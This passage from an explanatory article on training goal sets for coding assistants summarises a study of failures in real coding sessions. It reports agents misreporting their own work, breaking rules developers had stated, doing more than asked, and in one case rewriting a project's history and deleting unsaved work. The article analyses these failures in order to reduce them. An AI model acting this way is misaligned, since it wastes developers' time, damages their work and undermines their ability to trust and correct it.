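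Nie and colleagues also decided against using thumbs-up reactions directly as an RL reward. Users tend to ignore an early clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model trained to predict these reactions scores long replies above clarifying questions. Rewarding engagement avoids this problem and may be a reasonable goal for entertainment, but for someone with a tax question, the best reply might end the conversation.

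### How coding agents fail their users

Complaints give more detail than hearts or surviving code. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026 and drawn from SpecStory exports and SWE-chat. They define misalignment as a breakdown in which the agent departs from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer corrects it or objects. Episodes in which the developer quietly fixed the code or gave up don't count.

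GPT-5.4 found 29,896 possible episodes, and a second check kept the 16,118 that the conversation supported. Two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. The table shows the seven kinds of failure, which can overlap. Its last column is a judgement based on the descriptions, not a finding of the study.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Could a better goal set help? |
|---|---|---|
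| Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38.3% | Partly, if the goals include such rules |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Yes |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Not much |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Not much |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the fault | 11.6% | Not much |
| Did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% | Yes |
| Ran a command or tool incorrectly | 2.9% | Not much |

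Most failures only wasted developers' time and reduced their trust. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer had to check, repeat or redirect work, but nothing was damaged. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted the developer's unsaved work. Only 9.3% of episodes have a resolution in the logs, and in 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. Tang and colleagues warn that developers will find it harder to keep up this kind of supervision as agents do longer jobs in the background.

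Misread requests are the clearest argument for a better goal set. In 44% of them, the developer had left out something important. One agent took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, but the developer wanted separate pages. Training on short requests, with a user who can answer questions, would give an agent practice at noticing such gaps. These cases make up about 12% of all episodes.

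Agents that did too much often treated a question or a request for an explanation as permission to change the code. A goal set mined from merged changes could encourage this, because every task in it requires an edit. Adding questions that the agent should answer without editing any files might help. Misreading and overreach together account for about a third of the episodes, allowing for overlap.

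Rule-breaking is harder to classify. In 74% of these episodes, the agent failed to follow a clear instruction, so it didn't have to infer a hidden goal. For instance, some developers had told the agent to stop asking for confirmation or to make only a minimal change to a database. Repositories seldom record such rules, and the hidden tests would pass whether or not the agent obeyed them. Goals mined from coding sessions could include these rules, but the verifier would also have to check that the agent followed them. Misreporting also requires a better verifier, one that compares the agent's claims with what it did. Agents that write faulty code or misdiagnose a fault mainly need better programming skills, which ordinary mined tasks already train.

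Failures became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but rule-breaking and misreporting grew as a share of failures. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more than obedience to developers' rules or honest reporting. This would fit the widespread use of hidden tests as verifiers. But they didn't examine how any agent had been trained, and the models, the tools and the mix of users all changed during the period, so the study can't show that goal sets caused these failures or that better ones would prevent them.

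### The missing experiment

To settle the question, a developer could train the same starting model twice, on two goal sets that differ only in how often each kind of goal occurs. One set might match the mix of goals in merged pull requests, and the other the mix in requests sampled from a code editor. The simulator, verifier and number of training episodes would stay the same. The developer would then randomly assign real users to the two assistants and let them bring their own work. A few days later, the developer would ask the users whether they got what they wanted, and have experts check some of the results for faults the users missed.

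Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Suh et al. and Phan et al. changed the simulator but kept the goals fixed. Jin et al. varied the source of their data, comparing training on conversations from 1,268 users with training on a similar amount from 10. The assistant trained on the larger group's conversations was better, but a language model judged the results.

Nie and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained two copies of one model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version of their chatbot and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. With live users, the newer prompts led to 10.6% more use per active user and slightly more regular use. So the choice of prompts can matter outside the laboratory. However, each prompt included the chatbot's earlier replies as well as the user's messages, so the model may have gained from practising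 on conversations like its own rather than from a more realistic mixture of goals. The study also measured engagement, which does not show whether the chatbot served users better.

The experiment doesn't need a huge number of users. In the earlier invented example, an assistant trained on set A satisfied 58% of real requests and one trained on set B satisfied 67%. With one request per user, about 450 users per assistant would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 9,500 users per assistant, which is still feasible for a company with a popular product.

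Keeping the verifier the same would be harder. Adding plans and explanations to a goal set usually means adding a model to judge them, and any change in the assistant could then be due to the judge. The developer could use one judge to score every goal in both sets. Or it could start with goals that tests can check, and vary only the balance between bug fixes and new features, or between vague and complete requests.
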